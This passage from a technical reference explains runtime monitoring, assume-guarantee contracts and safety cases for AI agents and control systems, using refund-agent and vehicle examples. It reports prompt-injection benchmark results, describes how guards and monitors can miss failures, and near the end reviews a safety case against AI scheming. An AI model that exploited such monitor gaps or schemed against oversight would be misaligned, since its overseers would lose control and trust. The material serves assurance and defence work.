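Suppose the candidates are 5 and 3 m/s², but the ice allows only 2. The vehicle begins to brake 16.7 metres away, the distance the more cautious candidate requires. After a tenth of a second, the candidates predict 9.5 and 9.7 m/s, but the speedometer shows 9.8, so the algorithm discards both. The theorem no longer applies, and the vehicle cannot stop in time even if it keeps braking. The published algorithm is also dangerous at this point because it permits any action that all remaining candidates permit. When none remain, every action meets that condition, including full acceleration. An engineer who uses the method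 should add a rule that triggers the fail-safe action when no candidates remain.

A candidate that is true at first must also remain true. If the road is dry at first and icy 30 metres later, the vehicle may discard the icy candidate on the dry stretch and then have no warning of the ice. Restoring the full set of candidates, as in the simulation with the pedestrian, helps only if the program does so before the road changes.

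### Limits that loosen with evidence

A short list of candidates suits a choice between "dry" and "icy" better than it suits a quantity that can take any value. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, replace the list with bounds on unknown quantities. In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point on the track. Its real acceleration is θ*u* + φ, where *u* is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The proof covers all permitted values of the bounds, so it need not be repeated when the bounds change.

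The shield assumes the weakest braking that the current bounds allow. As the train measures its real acceleration, a statistical procedure tightens the bounds, and the shield lets the train brake later. Tighter bounds can only make the shield more permissive, so a measurement never reclassifies a safe state as unsafe. The measurements contain random noise, so the guarantee is probabilistic. It also depends on assumptions about the form of the equation and the size of the noise.

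In another version of the train example, conditions vary along the track. The slope is unknown, but the engineers assume a limit on how much its effect on the train can change per metre. A measurement therefore becomes less informative as the train moves away from where it was taken, so the shield widens its bound on that effect until a new measurement narrows it again.

The same approach could let a vehicle use the grip it measured 30 metres ago as weak evidence about the road ahead. But the limit on the rate of change suits hills better than ice. Grip can fall from 5 to 2 m/s² within one metre at the edge of a frozen puddle, and a limit high enough to allow that drop would make even a recent measurement nearly useless.

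## Which environment assumptions can be monitored

A frozen puddle can make a correct proof irrelevant, because the proof concerns a vehicle whose brakes always grip. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a general rule for such cases. An engineer establishes a guarantee for a model *m*, often with stored material *x* such as training data. The real system *w* then runs in an environment *e*. An assumption *A* is a statement that connects these four, and the rule is:

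*If (m, x) satisfies the guarantee, and A is true of (w, e, m, x), then (w, e) satisfies the guarantee.*

The operator's premise about approved actions is an assumption in this sense. When an assumption is false, the proof no longer supports any claim about the real system, but the system may still do no harm. For example, a spam filter caught the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 about machines that combine software with physical parts. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and tagged each assumption with one or more subjects. The most common subject, with 35.5% of the total, is the mathematical form of the model. Another 14.3% concern how closely the model matches the machine. Sensing and perception together account for only 8.5%, and assumptions about human behaviour and about faults or tampering are among the rarest.

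The survey left out research on security and human-machine interaction, which partly explains the last result. Li and colleagues also warn that their broad tag for the model's form may include some assumptions about sensors. Still, the rare subjects matter most to an agent's operator, because customers, colleagues and attackers all change the state in which an approved action runs.

Most of the assumptions were informal. Li and colleagues tried to write each one as a formula and counted the kinds of notation they needed. Terms for probability and statistics made up 14.1% of the total, and temporal logic, which expresses the order of events, made up 3.0%. Papers often replaced a probability with a fixed worst-case bound, which hides how much risk remains. One of the more precise assumptions is that a controller misses at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements. A program can test this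 while the machine runs by counting the missing measurements. Li and colleagues excluded sentences such as "the environment behaves reasonably" because nothing could show them to be false, which also means no program could test them.

### From an assumption to an alarm

Before deployment, engineers can prove that a program meets its guarantee *G* if the assumption *A* holds. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) adds a monitor that raises an alarm if *A* fails. If the monitor catches every failure, each run either meets the guarantee or sets off an alarm.

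Their example is a program that calculates the length of a journey from GPS readings. It assumes that each line of input contains a timestamp, a latitude between −90 and 90 and a longitude between −180 and 180, and that the timestamps never decrease. They build the monitor in three steps:

1. An analysis of the program's code extracts the order in which it reads values.
2. An engineer adds the conditions on those values, such as the range for latitude.
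3. A verification step confirms that no input satisfying the assumption can set off the alarm.

The third step rules out false alarms but not missed violations. The monitor is inside the program and receives each value only after an input library has processed the raw text and discarded some information. Sokolsky and colleagues compare two versions of the program that use different library functions, under two changes to the input.

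| Change to the input | Program that reads one value at a time | Program that reads one line at a time |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor adds an altitude to each line | Takes the altitude for the next timestamp, and the monitor soon raises alarms | Ignores the altitude and gives the right answer |
| The sensor stops sending line breaks | Gives the right answer | Reads only the first point and gives a wrong answer, with no alarm |

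In the last case, the monitor receives only valid values and never receives the missing points. A count of points at the end of the input would expose the loss. Engineers could also put the monitor inside the library, but they would need to know in detail how the library works.

Guards for agents have the same weakness. Suppose a guard queries a hosting company for the services that use a volume before letting an agent delete it, but the client library returns only the first page of the results. If the production service is on the second page, the guard misses it and allows the deletion.

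### Separate rules for the agent and its environment

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that applies this idea to agents that call tools. Each contract consists of an assumption and a guarantee, both of which are temporal rules, so they can refer to the order of events. The assumption may refer only to what the environment decides, such as tool results, incoming messages and permissions. The guarantee sets out the agent's duties and may also refer to the agent's calls and their arguments.

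For refunds, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information. The guarantee would be that the agent gets approval before each refund and stays within the authorised amount. ContrAgent checks both rules mechanically after each event, without a language model, and gives one of three verdicts:

- **IDLE:** the assumption has failed, and no later event can repair it.
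- **FAIL:** the agent has broken a duty beyond repair, and the assumption has not failed in this way.
- **ACTIVE:** neither has happened. A duty may still be outstanding, such as a confirmation that the agent must send after a refund. If the session ends without it, the verdict becomes FAIL.

IDLE means that a contract's assumption is false, so its guarantee no longer applies, as happened with the mine pump when methane and high water coincided. An operator could easily misread IDLE because it is the highest of the three values. It ranks highest because an agent cannot break a contract whose assumption is false.

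While the agent is running, ContrAgent intervenes as soon as it finds that an event has permanently broken either rule. It can block a proposed call, replace it with a safer one or refer it to a person, and it sends the model an explanation. If a tool's result violates the assumption, ContrAgent can withhold the result from the model. This protects the model's next decision but does not undo what the tool has already done.

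Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement with a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures that permit some requests and forbid others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

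The other three tests used recorded runs. On AgentDojo, ContrAgent reduced the attack success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. The lists of legitimate recipients in its contracts came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real operator would not have. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe.

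On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. But on every one of those tasks, it broke a procedural rule in at least one attempt. Much of that result comes from a ban on sending text and a tool call in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed four times with no violations rises from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

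These benchmarks measure the agent's conduct, not how reliably ContrAgent detects a failed assumption. For τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues left out every rule that depended on facts in the environment's database. ContrAgent receives only events that pass through the tool interface, and relies on the surrounding software to report them accurately. If someone connects a production service to a staging volume through a website, ContrAgent receives no event.

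### What a monitor can know

Whether a monitor could have helped in the earlier cases depends on when it could have read the relevant fact, and on who could have changed that fact afterwards. The following sorting is this reference's own. It runs from the assumptions that are easiest to check to those that no monitor can check:

1. Readable before the action, and somebody can hold it fixed until the action is complete.
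2. Readable before the action, but free to change.
3. Visible only through the action's effect.
4. Visible only as a frequency over many runs.
5. Not visible in any run.

| Kind | Assumption and case | Cheapest adequate check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The balance covers the transfer (overdrawn account) | Put the condition in the write itself |
| 1 | The shadow database is not the live one (Prisma) | Compare the two addresses, then fix the setting so that the agent cannot change it |
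| 1 | No form reaches an outsider (police tip) | Cut the connection, then submit a test form to an outside server |
| 2 | No production service uses the volume (PocketOS) | Look up the volume's users just before deletion, and keep an undo window |
| 2 | The page still offers what the agent read (browser agents) | Compare the page again just before the click |
| 2 | Methane and high water never coincide (mine pump) | Read both detectors before each pump command, and decide in advance which rule gives way |
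| 3 | The brakes slow the vehicle by 5 m/s² (icy road) | Brake briefly while there is still room to stop on ice |
| 4 | Page changes do not cluster around the agent's clicks (browser agents) | Record the times of both over many runs and compare them |
| 5 | Every admissible action leaves the world safe (missed rent payment) | None at run time; limit the possible loss and search for missing effects |

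If someone can enforce a condition, that is better than monitoring it. A database that blocks overdrafts is more useful than a monitor that reports them, and blocking them adds almost no overhead.

Sometimes a designer can turn a changeable fact into a fixed one. The browser agent's user allowed up to 600 dollars for a ticket, but the price could rise after the agent last checked the page. If the payment card had a 600-dollar limit, the card company would enforce the condition at the moment of payment, and the agent would no longer depend on the price staying the same.

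The mine's assumption is that methane and high water never occur together. According to *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019), a monitor has to base its verdict on the finite part of a run that it has observed. It can therefore report that the assumption is false as soon as it observes both conditions at once. Until then, it can report only that the assumption has not failed yet, because no number of safe readings proves that it never will.

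When an operator can discover a false assumption only by seeing an action's effect, they need a trial whose effect is harmless. In software, they can run the action on something expendable, much as a driver briefly taps the brakes. In the refund example, an overnight job deleted the files belonging to refunded orders. Anyone could have discovered this by refunding a test order with a file attached and checking for the file the next morning.

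Such checks seem to be uncommon even among engineers who build autonomous machines. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* reports a 2025 survey question on run-time monitoring with 34 respondents. While 29% said they monitored the values and ranges of variables, only 16% said they checked that a commanded action had achieved its intended result. Even that check would miss a side effect, because it covers only the intended result.

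A monitor that examines one run at a time cannot measure a frequency, which is a property of many runs. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) covers a wider family of properties of sets of runs, and its monitors observe a set of runs. By the rule of three, an operator who wants to claim that fewer than 0.3% of clicks land on a changed page needs about 1,000 clicks without a failure. A rise in the true rate could also go unnoticed for hundreds of clicks, because an increase from 0.3% to 0.9% would raise the expected number of failures in 500 clicks only from 1.5 to 4.5. Recording frequencies is adequate for accidental changes, but less so for attacks, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

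### Assumptions that nobody has written down

A monitor cannot check during a run whether every effect of an action has been listed, because it compares events with the list and has no entry for an omitted effect. An experiment by Xiao and colleagues separates this problem from misread data. They replayed 5,435 unsafe runs from SOPBench, and their contracts caught 75.1% of them. When they gave ContrAgent perfect information about the most influential fact in its rules, the figure rose only to 75.4%. They attribute the runs it still missed to gaps in the contracts' coverage.

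*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) acknowledges that capturing and validating every assumption implicit in a design is generally very hard. It proposes comparing the system's predicted and observed behaviour with expected standards, which can reveal the consequences of a false assumption without identifying the assumption itself. This helps if the consequences appear in something people already measure. A sudden rise in complaints about missing files would lead somebody to investigate the overnight job, but only after customers had lost their files.

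*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) sets the more modest aim of making the critical assumptions visible and attaching each one to the claim it supports. It also points out that any change to a system can invalidate earlier evidence and approvals. An operator can use a program to detect some of these changes, such as a new version of the refund tool or a newly scheduled overnight job, even though no program can detect that a list of effects is incomplete. Either change is a reason to withdraw the tool from the action list until somebody has reviewed its effects again.

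Some unwritten assumptions are easy to check once somebody thinks of them. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes Crane as saying that PocketOS would never have stored its token if it had known the token could delete volumes. Reading the token's permissions before the agent started would have shown that it could.

### Errors of the monitor

Suppose the operator with forty thousand logged calls adds a monitor for one assumption, which is false for one call in a thousand. The monitor catches 95% of those failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless calls. Over the three months, it would catch 38 of the 40 failures but also raise about 800 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 40 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would then be real. When failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate adds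 far more to the operator's workload than a small improvement in detection does.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists ways a monitor can fail, including too many alerts, incomplete coverage, outdated information, wrong thresholds and interrupted service. It recommends that engineers specify in advance how the system should behave when a monitor fails. For a guard that depends on a lookup, the important decision is how to respond when the lookup times out. Blocking the deletion of a volume causes a short delay, but allowing it can destroy a database.

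Engineers using the framework also specify five things for each monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the alarm threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. The deadline is especially important because a correct alarm can still come too late, as it did on the icy road.

### Combining the confidence of several monitors

An action usually depends on several assumptions, and a monitor may not be able to establish with certainty whether each one holds. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) first prove a system safe under explicit assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds, and combine the estimates into one figure.

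A monitor is *calibrated* if its estimates match the observed frequencies, so that when it reports an 80% probability that an assumption holds, the assumption holds in 80% of those cases. It is *conservative* if it never overstates that probability. Overstatement is the worse error for safety because it can allow a dangerous action to continue.

If safety requires two assumptions to hold, the simplest ways to combine their estimated probabilities are to multiply or average them. Suppose one monitor reports 95% and the other 10%. The product is 9.5%, but the average is 52.5%, which hides that one assumption has probably failed. The product also falls as assumptions are added, so ten independent assumptions that each have a 99% chance of holding have only about a 90% chance of all holding.

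Ruchkin and colleagues tested both methods, using a weighted average, on two simulated systems controlled by neural networks. One was a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, and the other was an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and sometimes has a stuck fin. They monitored two assumptions for each system. When the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded in 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%, so a failed assumption was a good but imperfect sign of trouble.

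The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone. Its estimates were off by an average of 13 percentage points for the car and 11 for the underwater vehicle, compared with 22 and 19 for the weighted average. But in the range of estimates where the product was most overconfident, it overstated the chance of safety by about 18 points in both systems.

Ruchkin and colleagues then adjusted the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. This made the product conservative for the underwater vehicle but barely changed its worst error for the car. One of the car's monitors had become more cautious on average but less cautious when it reported more than 90% confidence, the range in which an operator would be most likely to let the system continue. They suggest using such figures as an early warning rather than as the final decision on safety.

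Their error bounds cover only two assumptions and require a form of independence between them. They write that treating assumptions as independent is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. That exception applies when safety needs only one of the two assumptions to hold, but not when it needs both. Suppose each assumption holds 90% of the time and a single cause always breaks both together. If safety needs both, independence gives 81% and the true figure is 90%, so the estimate is still conservative. If safety needs only one, as with a main sensor and a backup, independence gives 99% but the true figure is still 90%, so the operator would expect one failure in a hundred when the actual rate is one in ten.

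### The objection about sensors

A sceptic can object that monitoring only moves the assumption to the sensor. Instead of trusting that the road is dry, the engineer trusts the speedometer. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) notes that researchers in run-time verification have traditionally assumed that the monitor perceives everything accurately, and that faulty sensors often make this false.

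The objection is correct that an assumption remains, but the new one is usually easier to test. An engineer can measure a speedometer's error in a workshop, but nobody can test every stretch of road in advance. Harm also now requires both the original assumption and the monitor to fail. If the assumption fails in one call in a thousand and the monitor misses one in twenty of those failures, one call in 20,000 has an undetected failure.

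That calculation is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to miss a failure when the failure matters most. This may not hold when one error can affect both the monitor and the agent. If a guard and an agent read the same configuration file, and the file labels the production database as staging, the guard will confirm the agent's mistake every time. The guard needs a source that the same error cannot corrupt, such as the hosting company's record of which services are connected.

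Operators can also test the sensor directly. Before relying on a lookup, a guard can query a volume known to be in production and check that the result identifies it as such. This test would expose a broken connection or a wrong account, and could easily be repeated every hour. It would not show that the hosting company's records are correct for every other volume.

Sometimes a monitor cannot measure the quantity of interest and has to work without it. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) study an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from the images. The aircraft may have no other way to determine its true position, so a monitor cannot directly check whether the estimates are right.

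The method starts with models of the controller and the aircraft's motion, leaving out the camera and the network. An algorithm then calculates the least restrictive condition on the position estimates that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway. If another sensor can supply the true position, the condition can use that as well as the estimates. Otherwise, it uses the estimates alone. This works because the controller's commands depend on the estimates, and the motion model determines where those commands can take the aircraft. A sequence of estimates that passes the monitor is therefore safe within the model, even if some estimates are wrong.

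The condition on estimates alone is stricter, so it may reject sequences that would have been safe. It also relies on the model of the aircraft's motion, which could be wrong on a wet taxiway. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) similarly uses stated assumptions to draw conclusions about events that a monitor cannot observe. For example, if every successful refund creates a ledger entry within five seconds, a missing entry after six seconds shows that the refund failed. But if the ledger is merely slow, that conclusion is false, and an agent that reissues the refund will pay the customer twice.

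## A worked safety argument for an agent limited to approved actions

Suppose the owner of an online shop has added guards and monitors to a refund agent and now has to persuade a safety reviewer that the agent can keep running. Operators of oil platforms, railways and military aircraft face a similar task, and many of them write a safety case, a document that explains why a system is safe enough to use. The top *claim* in a safety case is what the author wants to establish. The *evidence* includes test results, logs and proofs. The *argument* is the step-by-step reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

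People who write safety cases can easily look for support and overlook problems. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years. An operator could make the same mistake by assuming an agent is safe because its logs have shown no problems for three months.

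Eliminative argumentation counters this bias. Goodenough and colleagues start from the premise that confidence in a claim grows only as people identify reasons to doubt it and eliminate them. A successful test therefore adds no confidence until someone can name the doubt it removes. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) outlines a different method, in which authors build a positive argument and then search systematically for defeaters.

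### Doubting the claim, the evidence or the step between them

Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater, which they illustrate with Tweety, the bird assumed to fly:

- A **rebutting** defeater is a counterexample to the claim: Tweety is a penguin.
- An **undermining** defeater casts doubt on the evidence: Tweety is really a bat.
- An **undercutting** defeater accepts the evidence but gives a reason why the conclusion may not follow: Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is still too young.

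The shop's owner starts with this top claim:

*No customer loses money through the agent's actions.*

The evidence is a complete log of 10,000 refund calls, all with labels on the action list. Proof that a refund left a customer 50 dollars short would rebut the claim, and calls missing from the log would undermine the evidence. But the gap between label and effect mainly produces undercutting defeaters, which are reasons why a customer could lose money even if the log is complete and every label in it is correct, so better logging can't resolve them.

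Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, make this weakness easier to spot by dividing the use of evidence into two steps. The first establishes something measured, here that every call had an approved label. The second goes from there to something useful, here that no customer lost money. To judge the second step, they suggest measures such as

log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | ¬*C*)],

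where *E* is the evidence and *C* the useful claim. The measure is large if the evidence is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. With a working guard that blocks every unlisted call, all the calls that run will have approved labels, whether or not customers lose money. Both probabilities are therefore 1, and the measure is log 1, or zero. On their own, the labels are no evidence about customers' money.

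Assurance 2.0 also requires a side-claim, which states what else must be true for a step to be valid. For the refund agent, it would be a version of the operator's missing premise that every refund call with an approved label leaves customers no worse off. Reviewers can attach defeaters to any part of the argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats a claim as unsupported while a defeater against it is unresolved, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. The argument stands if an investigation refutes the defeater, but if the defeater is confirmed, the argument's authors must change the argument or the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough. A confirmed defeater usually makes the claim unsupported rather than false, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

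### Four defeaters for the refund agent

The shop and its problems are invented. Each of these cases is compatible with a perfect log of approved calls:

- **Arguments:** A customer returns goods worth 90 dollars. The agent refunds 9 dollars, and the shop closes the return.
- **State:** A customer has sold her shop account since placing the order, so the new holder gets the refund.
- **Timing:** The agent reads that a customer is owed 40 dollars. Before the refund runs, the warehouse records a second parcel from her, so the shop now owes her 90. The agent refunds 40, and the shop closes the return.
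- **Unlisted side effect:** The overnight job that treats refunded orders as cancelled also voids any repair plans sold with them. A customer who receives 10 dollars for a late delivery loses a plan that cost 60.

| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it | What remains | How the claim must narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | A comparison of every order number and amount with the warehouse's return record | The warehouse may have recorded the wrong item | The refund matches the return record |
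| State | A lookup showing that the person who placed the order still holds the account | The customer may have sold the account privately | The buyer still holds the account according to the shop's records |
| Timing | Tests showing that the payment system rejects a refund if the return record has changed since the agent read it | Something may change later, for example at the customer's bank | The match holds when the payment system accepts the refund |
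| Unlisted side effect | Trial refunds on test orders with every extra the shop sells, followed by a comparison of the customer's records 30 days later | Losses may appear later, in other records or after a software update | The claim covers only the records compared, for 30 days, with the tested software |

These answers combine several of the responses that Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, lists for evidence against a claim. The authors of a safety case can fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the contrary evidence is mistaken, or accept lower confidence. The conditional write fixes the system, and the trial refunds would show the owner that the overnight job needs fixing too. Even after these repairs, the owner can defend only a restricted claim:

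*When the payment system accepts a refund from the agent, the amount matches the return record, and the buyer still holds the account according to the shop's records. While the shop runs the tested software, the refund causes no loss in the customer's card payments, balance, vouchers or repair plans within 30 days.*

This claim is less reassuring than the original, but a reviewer can see which losses it excludes and decide whether they matter. For example, if the warehouse often records the wrong item, matching its records does little to protect customers.

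Investigating a defeater can also make a claim more demanding. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an electrician who argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. A reviewer objects that any of them could fail soon. The revised claim is that the light will keep working for a stated time, which also needs evidence.

### Invented numbers for the refund agent

Now suppose that in 10,000 refund calls, the assumption about the account holder is false 50 times, and that each of those refunds costs a customer money unless a monitor stops it. If the monitor catches 90% of them, the expected number of harmful calls that get through is

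10,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.90) = 5.

The monitor must catch at least 49 of every 50 failures (98%) to bring this down to one or fewer.

The top claim is that *no* customer loses money, so an average of one loss does not satisfy it. If the monitor's misses are independent, a 98% catch rate leaves a 64% chance that at least one of 50 harmful calls gets through (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The monitor would have to catch about 99.9% of harmful calls to have a 95% chance of stopping all 50.

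Other listed assumptions add terms of the same form. If assumption *i* is false *n*ᵢ times and its monitor catches a share *d*ᵢ of those failures, the expected total of uncaught failures is the sum of *n*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ), as long as no call breaks two assumptions at once.

This sum omits any assumption that nobody has listed. Suppose the overnight job voids the repair plans of 30 other customers, and nobody at the shop knows. With a 98% monitor for account holders, the owner calculates an expected loss of 1, but the true figure is 31. Even a perfect one would reduce it only to 30. The owner cannot add the missing term, because nobody has counted these failures or built a monitor for them. Leaving it out is equivalent to entering zero, which assumes without evidence that no such side effect exists.

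### Whether a doubt can be a probability

The owner could instead estimate how likely it is that the list of defeaters is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, support such estimates as subjective probabilities, which express how strongly an assessor believes something. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate code analysis gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, for a combined confidence of 99.5%. But if the assessors are only 90% confident in the side-claim that the methods are different enough, the overall confidence falls to about 89.5%.

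Suppose the shop's owner is 99% confident in the answers to the four listed defeaters taken together, but only 70% confident that the list is complete. By the same rule, overall confidence is 0.99 × 0.70, or about 69%. Complete confidence in the answers would raise it only to 70%, so the owner should spend the next month looking for more side effects instead of improving the monitors.

Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that words can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure.

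NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) make the main case against such numbers. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they examined twelve techniques and found implausible results for nine. One technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when confidence in the completeness of its hazard list was 85%. Lowering confidence in the list to 0.1% only reduced confidence in safety to 86.4%.

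With another technique, merging nineteen hazards into one reduced the calculated support for the safety claim from 0.765 to 0.079, although the system and the evidence had not changed. An owner using that technique could raise that figure by splitting one well-answered doubt into many.

Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the techniques work. The strongest evidence was an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They also found no trustworthy source for the figures that assessors must supply, and they warn that people may trust a precise-looking result more than they should.

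Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these counterexamples because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted the argument's logic and dealt with its defeaters. Reviewers with almost no confidence in a hazard list would reject the argument before that stage. If they did continue, multiplying by their 0.1% confidence in the list would bring confidence in safety below 0.1%. Bloomfield and Rushby have also stopped recommending their earlier formulas for general use, because the results kept falling as arguments grew and hardly depended on their content.

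The reply deals with the counterexamples but not with the lack of trustworthy inputs. The owner can measure the monitor's 90% catch rate by running test refunds for accounts known to have changed hands. No comparable test exists for the 70%, because nobody knows how many side effects are missing from the list. That figure can help the owner decide where to look next, but it is weak evidence that customers are safe. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's own rule, the owner also can't calculate confidence in the original claim, because reviewers already have four reasons to reject its side-claim.

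Goodenough and colleagues count eliminated doubts instead of using probabilities. In their keypad example, they find six doubts about the markings and eliminate four. They write the result as 4|6, read "four out of six", and stress that it is not a fraction. They care most about which doubts remain, and here the two are that the users in the trials were not typical and that the conditions were not typical. Diemert and colleagues rate confidence on a scale of words. In their example, code inspection and unit tests give "moderate" confidence that a sorting program has no defects, and a formal proof would raise it. Neither method can account for a doubt that nobody has raised.

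### When to stop looking for defeaters

People can always invent another doubt, as McCarthy showed with the leaking boat. Goodenough and colleagues stop raising doubts about a point when it is so obvious that no further doubt would be credible. Bloomfield and Rushby set a similar but more demanding standard, which they call indefeasibility. The people who write and review the safety argument must be confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to use the system.

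Both standards depend on what people find credible, and people who have never heard of the overnight job may not think to look for it. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that listing doubts only replaces the question of whether the argument is complete with the question of whether the list is complete. To answer the second question, they suggest arguing that the search for doubts was sound, for example because experienced people used a systematic method, and telling stakeholders about the doubt that remains.

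For the refund agent, the owner could systematically list every program in the shop's software that reads refund records and have somebody explain what each one does. The list is finite, so the search can be finished, and it would include the overnight job. This method does not cover software at the payment provider or the customer's bank, so the claim has to exclude losses that arise there.

The search also becomes outdated when somebody installs a new program. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each judgment about a defeater, so that reviewers know when to reconsider it. Here the assumption would be that no other program reads refund records.

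### How safety cases for AI treat tools and environment

Two documents from 2026 raise similar doubts about safety cases for advanced AI models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines an argument that a model lacks the stealth and situational awareness it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, and situational awareness means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

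The reviewers object that a model may need less of both than the argument assumes, because its environment can supply part of each. For instance, information might leak into the model's prompt, or the software that links the model's steps might combine individually harmless actions into a harmful sequence, much as six permitted refunds can add up to a forbidden total.

They also found that the claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" was too broad, because DeepMind's reasoning concerned only scheming in one particular setting inside a company. The shop's owner made the same mistake by claiming that no customer loses money at all.

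*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case that builds on DeepMind's and includes a table of defeaters, or doubts about the case. One, listed as acknowledged but still open, is that tools, memory and accumulated context might give the deployed system a capacity for stealth that the model lacked when evaluators tested it. The paper argues that open defeaters do not mean the case will fail, and that many matter less here because the case also relies on oversight and other safeguards. But under the rules of Assurance 2.0, any claim that depends on the deployed system lacking that capacity would be unsupported until somebody resolved the doubt or justified accepting it as a residual risk.

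Wu and colleagues propose single-use grants that tie an approval to one exact action. They state that their scheme does not establish that the evidence behind an approval is true, that the action runs as approved, or that its outcome in the outside world is correct. Those properties depend on separate assumptions about each deployment. A shop that adopted the scheme would still need its own evidence about return records, account holders and overnight jobs.
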